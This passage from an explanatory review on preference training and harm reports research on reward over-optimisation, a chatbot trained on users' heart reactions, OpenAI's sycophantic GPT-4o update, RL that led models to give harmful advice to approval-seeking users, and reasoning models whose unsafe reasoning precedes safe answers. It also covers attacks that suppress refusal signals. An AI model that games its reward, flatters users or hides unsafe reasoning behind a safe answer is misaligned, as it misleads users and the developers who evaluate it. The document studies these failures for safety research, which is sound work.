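The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

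Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further brings no benefit, because the data cannot tell the policy which of the remaining answers are better. The logarithm also makes progress expensive. If the gain followed this formula exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

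The formula closely fitted the peak gold scores in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, even after noise had changed a third of the labels. However, the tests involved selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, without training any policies.

Aouad and colleagues note that combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, though this would not correct mistakes in the labels that all the models were trained on.

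None of these experiments measured harm, and all of them treated the gold rater's judgements as correct. Gao and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation, because human labels can also differ from what people want.

### Training on users' hearts

Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart, or "Love" reaction, on a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a third reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to come back the following week.

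The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a message would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom reward them. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the team relied on the safety reward to correct the problem.

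They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, and the safety prompts were adversarial. An affectionate but unwise reply to an ordinary user might therefore get a high Love score without getting a safety score.

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
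|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions. The paper's introduction claims that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but its results contradict this.

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful.

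Unlike the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, hearts kept rising as the weight increased. The Love model had correctly learned what earns a heart, so copying users' reactions more accurately would not have solved the problem. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Because hearts were both the training target and the main measure of success, the live test could not measure what users who didn't give hearts thought.

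Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. That should discourage pointless goodbyes, but it would do less to discourage unwise answers that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for people's mental health.

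The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had to choose between the favourable measurements and the testers' unease, and it released the model because users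 had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Thumbs-up ratings were part of the new reward and also among the measures OpenAI used in its user trials, so the good result was weak evidence that the model's advice was sound. OpenAI published no figures on this and described its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed compared with the other changes. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let such problems block a launch.

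### When the user wants bad advice

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied the effect of users' approval under more controlled conditions. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward came from a language model that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be.

Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they would be happier with an answer that was bad for them, and the other half were open to good advice. For a gameable user, the judge might be told that the user wanted to drink and was looking for an excuse. A second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the answers to gameable users were than the answers to the other half.

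They used three settings. In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapist and its instructions describe the gameable users as insecure and easily persuaded. In Action Advice, a general assistant has to infer from the tone of a message that the user wants approval. In Political Question-Answer, the harmful behaviour is adopting the user's political views instead of giving a balanced answer.

After training in the Action Advice setting, one model told an aspiring fashion model that she would be "a fool not to try" smoking to stay thin. When a stressed new parent asked for healthy alternatives, the same model suggested talking to a doctor.

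Larger models tended to have a smaller harm gap in Therapy Talk (rank correlation −0.84) but a larger one in Action Advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). To find out why, the researchers made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk, one step at a time. Presenting the assistant as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only after the researchers had also added descriptions of the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in tone. Larger models seem to be better at noticing both explicit warnings, which make them more careful, and a user's tone, which helps them work out whom to please.

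Earlier safety training explains the protection in Therapy Talk. When two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training went through the same process, both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. GRPO learns only from answers that the model itself writes, so if the model hardly ever encourages drug use, there is little such behaviour to reinforce. The protection was hard to predict. Three Qwen models showed no harm gap at the start, yet the one with 4 billion parameters ended up more harmful than the smaller ones. Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict the outcome either.

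Eshuijs and colleagues argue that harmful answers could earn a high reward but were not needed to earn one. In both advice settings, a model could raise its reward by asking the user questions, and larger models in Therapy Talk earned high rewards with answers that were much less harmful. But cautious phrases, refusals and suggestions to see a professional lowered the reward in Therapy Talk, so the judge discouraged some safe behaviour. The argument is weakest for politics, where agreement with the user's ideology explained most of the reward.

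The users were simulated, and the judge that supplied the reward often gave different estimates of their satisfaction than a second language model did. Real people might reward flattery either less or more. The models were also much smaller than current assistants, so it is unclear which of the two patterns would continue in larger ones.

### Qualities that raters were not asked about

Paid raters can also leave things out. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four older models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and was then trained with either PPO or DPO. The table compares the finished models with the untuned ones.

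| Quality | Test | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | No clear change |
| Stereotypical bias | Share of 1,152 prejudiced statements the model agreed with | Rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 (150% higher on average) |
| Ethics | Share of immoral acts the model failed to recognise | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
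| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Fell by 25% on average |
| Privacy | Share of prompts on which the model revealed private details | Rose by 12% on average |

Toxicity may have stayed level because the preferred answers were not much less toxic than the rejected ones. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected answers.

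Li and colleagues attribute the increase in bias to sycophancy, which the model may have learned from the helpfulness comparisons. A simpler habit of saying "yes" could explain both the worse bias score and the better ethics score. The bias test counted each "yes" to a prejudiced statement as biased. The ethics test asked whether an act was against human morality, and "yes" was always the right answer because every act in the test was wrong.

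The privacy test is also a weak measure of harm. The user gave the model a piece of information, asked it to keep the information private, and then asked for it back. By answering, the model ignored an instruction, but it revealed the information only to the person who had supplied it. A real leak would expose someone's details to a third party.

Most of the changes in bias and truthfulness came from imitating the preferred answers, before any optimisation with PPO or DPO, so less optimisation would not have prevented them. Chehbouni and colleagues found many confused or harmful answers counted as harmless in the same dataset, so developers with better data may get better results. Still, nobody had asked the raters to compare the answers for prejudice or privacy, and the training did not improve the models on either.

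### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, not for the reasoning it writes first. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to five open models and had other language models judge the reasoning and the answer separately. Reasoning counted as safe if it contained no harmful content overall, or if, in at least one sentence, the model recognised the harmful intent and used this to refuse or change course.

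The table shows how often one part was safe and the other was not. It also shows how often the final answer was unsafe.

| Model | Mismatch (StrongREJECT) | Unsafe answers (StrongREJECT) | Mismatch (SafeChain) | Unsafe answers (SafeChain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8% | 0.6% | 20.8% | 27.6% |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | 23.6% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 42.8% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% | 20.2% |
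| DS-Qwen2-14B | 26.2% | 39.0% | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% |

A mismatch can mean unsafe reasoning before a safe answer or safe reasoning before an unsafe one. The researchers say that the first kind is more common, but these figures cannot confirm it for every model. DS-Qwen2-14B gave unsafe answers to 39% of the StrongREJECT requests, which is higher than its mismatch rate there, so all of its mismatches could be of the second kind. Gemma4-8B's answers were almost always safe on the same test, so in at least 5% of cases it must have reasoned unsafely before answering safely.

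The gap widened when the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, as an attacker might. Gemma's answers to the StrongREJECT requests were still safe 97.4% of the time, but the mismatch rate rose to 37.4%. In at least 35% of cases, a rater who saw only the answer would have approved a response with unsafe reasoning. This matters most when users can read the reasoning, because a final refusal does not remove dangerous details from it.

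Zhou and colleagues blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. As evidence, they show that the models' internal activity differs more clearly between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer than just before the reasoning. That fits their explanation, but reasoning through a request may itself make the difference clearer, whatever the reward. A direct test would train the same model with and without a reward for its reasoning.

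Their proposed method, SARA, rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers, and they report that it greatly reduces mismatches while preserving helpfulness. It uses a judge like the one in their tests, which can rate reasoning as safe on the basis of a single sentence that recognises the harm and turns away from it. A policy trained hard against such a judge could learn to include that sentence without changing the rest of its reasoning.

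## Do models know that their harmful answers are harmful?

Answer D, the friendly guide that lists a dangerous combination of cleaning products as safe, could come from a model that never learned the products are dangerous together, or from one that gives the correct warning whenever a user asks about them directly. Better information would help only the first model.

A model can "know" that an answer is harmful in three senses. It may label the answer harmful when asked. Its internal activity may differ between harmful and harmless text, regardless of how it labels them. Or it may use that difference when it answers, by refusing or leaving out the dangerous part. Only the third sense makes answers safer, and a model that labels a request harmful may still comply with it.

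### Telling ignorance from unused knowledge

If the model calls its guide safe when a developer asks about it in a new conversation, it may not know that the two products are dangerous to mix, or it may have missed the mistake in a long text. Asking it directly about mixing the two products is a better test of whether it knows the danger.

The developer can then add the missing fact to the original prompt. If the model could not state the fact before and now writes a safe guide, the mistake came from not knowing it. Alternatively, the developer can ask the model to check the guide for dangers without naming any. If the model then corrects the mistake, it had the knowledge but wasn't using it. Asking for a check also hints that something is wrong, so the developer should make the same request for harmless guides to see whether the model objects to those too.

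### Asking for a safety check

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle ordinary tasks when the user's text is harmful. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts, each paired with nine tasks such as translating, summarising or polishing. For each text, GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks, GPT-4 Turbo on 1.9 and Llama 3 on 0.2. Across all models, 51% of translations were harmful, compared with 7% of responses when the task was to write new posts on the text's topic.

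In a smaller experiment, six of the older models were asked to translate 94 hateful texts. When instructed to check the text for safety first, five of the models gave harmful responses less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. The models' decisions to translate or refuse matched their own safety verdicts more than 93% of the time. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can distinguish harmful from harmless content but don't always use this ability.

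The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Telling the models to check whether a text was harmful clearly made them more cautious, but all 94 texts were harmful, so the results can't show how well the models distinguished harmful texts from harmless ones. A model that called every text harmful once told to check would have produced the same results, including the close match between verdicts and actions. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose harmful responses rose by 23 points, apparently because it had been using some judgement without being asked.

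### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Researchers can also look for the distinction inside the model. At each point in a text, the model's activity is a long list of numbers. To extract a direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activity over each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

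$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction from harmless to harmful would be (1, 0), so a new request with a high first number would look harmful.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, builds on earlier experiments that used this method to separate harmfulness from refusal. Activity at the end of the user's request gave a harmfulness direction, and activity slightly later, at the end of the fixed marker before the model's answer, gave a refusal direction. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*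 also reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoning model.

The earlier researchers tested what each direction does by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activity while it processes a request. When Llama 3 received harmless requests, adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100% of the time, and adding the harmfulness direction up to 94%. Because both directions caused refusals, the researchers also asked the models whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the models call the requests harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

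The harmfulness direction also varied with the type of harm. On requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting the direction for that category changed Qwen2's verdict to "No" every time. Subtracting the average direction over all categories did so 52% of the time, and subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time. Models seem to have several related signals for different harms instead of one general signal.

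The same researchers used the harmfulness signal to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly:

| Model | Harmful requests it fulfilled, classed as harmful | Harmless requests it refused, classed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In all three models, the signal correctly classed as harmful more than half of the harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so the model often distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones without acting on the difference. The signal also correctly classed as harmless most of the requests that the model wrongly refused, which suggests that something other than detected harm, such as an alarming word, triggered those refusals. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2, the signal classed over 40% of the fulfilled harmful requests as harmless. Those models may not have detected the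 harm, or the signal may have been a poor measure of what they detected.

### Recognising harm while writing it

A model that fails to detect the harm in a request might still detect it in its own answer. Chua and colleagues extracted a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of the answers. They then examined three kinds of attack that had made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests.

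While the model read the prompt, one attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Another suppressed the harmfulness signal instead. In both cases, the harmfulness signal during the answer was about as strong as in ordinary harmful answers. The refusal signal also returned, but by then the model had started to comply. Under the third attack, the prompt looked almost as benign as a harmless one, and the signals during the answer were much weaker. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the separate directions appeared in all five model families tested.

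HARC, which stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, trains a model so that the harmfulness and refusal signals appear together. For a harmful request, part of the loss is

$$\max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activity points along each direction, and $m$ is the minimum that the researchers want. The loss is zero only if both signals reach $m$. For harmless requests, the training pushes both signals down. It applies the same rule to the answers, so a signal that appears only after the model starts writing can still lead to a refusal.

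The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless prompts. The third column covers only the attack that produced the weakest harmfulness signal.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded (average of four kinds) | Attacks that succeeded (weakest signal) | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
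| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no further training | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced successful attacks more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did. This suggests that the models had information about harm that ordinary fine-tuning did not connect to refusal. The lower over-refusal is harder to interpret because HARC, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, also penalised drift from the original model on harmless prompts.

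HARC helped least against the attack with the weakest signal. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens an existing signal and cannot create one. However, they describe this attack inconsistently. They measured a weak signal in the original model during the answer, but they write in their discussion of limitations that the model treats such inputs as fully benign throughout. Finding no signal would be better evidence that the model doesn't know its answer is harmful, since even a weak signal would mean that it partly recognizes the harm.

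### Harm or just alarming words?

A direction reflects any average difference between two sets of text. If the harmful set contains more commands or more words like "bomb", the direction may partly reflect those differences. A model writing about bombs must also represent the topic, even if it doesn't represent whether the text is harmful.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this concern with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but 0% to 43% accurate on harmful prompts from two other datasets. A simple classifier that used counts of words and short phrases, and none of the model's activity, did nearly as well on the familiar datasets.

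Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the wording similar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 21% of one set of these harmless prompts as harmless, but 98% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as malicious.

These results show that the probes relied on phrasing and trigger words, but the models might still have a better representation of harm that the probes missed. The steering experiments are stronger evidence because changing the activity also changed the models' stated verdicts. But a classifier based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal recognised only 20% to 51% of harmful texts in each category of a moderation dataset. With examples from each category added, it recognised 83% to 95%. Chua and colleagues took their harmful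 and harmless prompts from different datasets, so differences in style could have affected their directions too.

### Judging harm and producing it

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, avoided some of these problems by changing the model's parameters instead of reading its activity. They looked for parameters that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, then set them to zero. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attack. The models could still identify harmful requests and explain the dangers.

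Removing the parameters that supported refusal had the opposite effect, and the models could still write harmful answers. Judging harm and writing answers depend on largely separate parameters, so good judgement about harm doesn't guarantee safe answers. The altered models did become more likely to refuse, even when asked only to classify or explain a request, so the researchers had to bypass those refusals to measure the models' judgement.

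Preference training may contribute to this separation. In tests on successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, the researchers could impair harmful writing beyond the effect of refusal only in versions from the DPO stage or later. Those versions had also received more training, so this is only suggestive evidence that the preference labels themselves contribute.

### When the model really is ignorant

No internal signal can show whether the person asking about the locked car owns it, because the prompt does not contain that information. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledged that context of use strongly affects whether content is harmful. Rewording a request, as in OpenAI's o3 example, can change the user's apparent intent without changing their real intent. But a model can know that an answer would help a thief without knowing whether the user is one. The developer and raters have to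 decide how much weight to give that risk.

The evidence that models recognise harm comes mostly from openly harmful requests and texts. It reveals little about whether they recognise answers that are harmful only because of a factual error, such as a wrong drug dose or a mistaken guide to cleaning products. A model may lack the correct facts, just as Plaut's agents lacked the list of risks that their evaluator had.

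Fine-tuning can also damage a model's judgement of what is harmful. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that some altered models fulfil harmful requests but still label them as harmful, while others largely lose the ability to do so.

### Changing only the rater

A model that recognises harm and answers anyway may have learned to do so from its ratings. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data. Or the ratings may have been sound but covered too few kinds of request. Chu and colleagues reviewed 500 samples from Anthropic's preference data and found none that resembled a request to translate harmful text. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse requests for hateful text without learning to refuse to translate it.

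The review is weak evidence about the nine models, none of which came from Anthropic. Finding no examples in 500 random samples would also be consistent with a true share of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

A developer could test whether the ratings contribute to the harm by training two copies of one model with the same method, prompts and pairs of answers, but different raters. One rater would follow the original instructions, and the other would mark down answers that contain the harm in question. A third rater, who supplied none of the training labels, would then judge how both copies answer new harmful prompts and similar harmless ones. If the second copy gave fewer harmful answers without refusing more harmless requests, the original ratings probably caused part of the harm.

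If the two copies did equally badly, the developer could go back to the original rater and try other changes. The table shows the expected effect of each change on harmful answers if only one explanation were true.

| Cause of the harm | Change the rater | Add the missing facts to the prompt | Train on more kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings rewarded it | Large drop | Little change | Little change |
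| The model lacked facts | Little change | Large drop | Little change |
| Training did not generalise | Little change | Little change | Large drop |

Real results would probably be mixed, and the model can also learn facts from the new ratings. If the second rater marks down every wrong dose, the model may learn the right doses from the labels. The developer should therefore focus on harms that the starting model already identifies when asked, and use different examples for the test. Some answer pairs must also contrast a correct guide with a harmful one. If both answers in every pair list the dangerous combination as safe, changing the rater can't teach the model to prefer a correct guide.

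For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful answers from 10% to 5%, the developer would need about 435 prompts for each copy. The developer would also need to repeat the training runs to rule out luck.

Existing studies are close to this design but also change something else. Chua and colleagues kept the data the same and changed the training method. Plaut compared agents trained on two evaluators' scores but also changed the evaluator used for testing.
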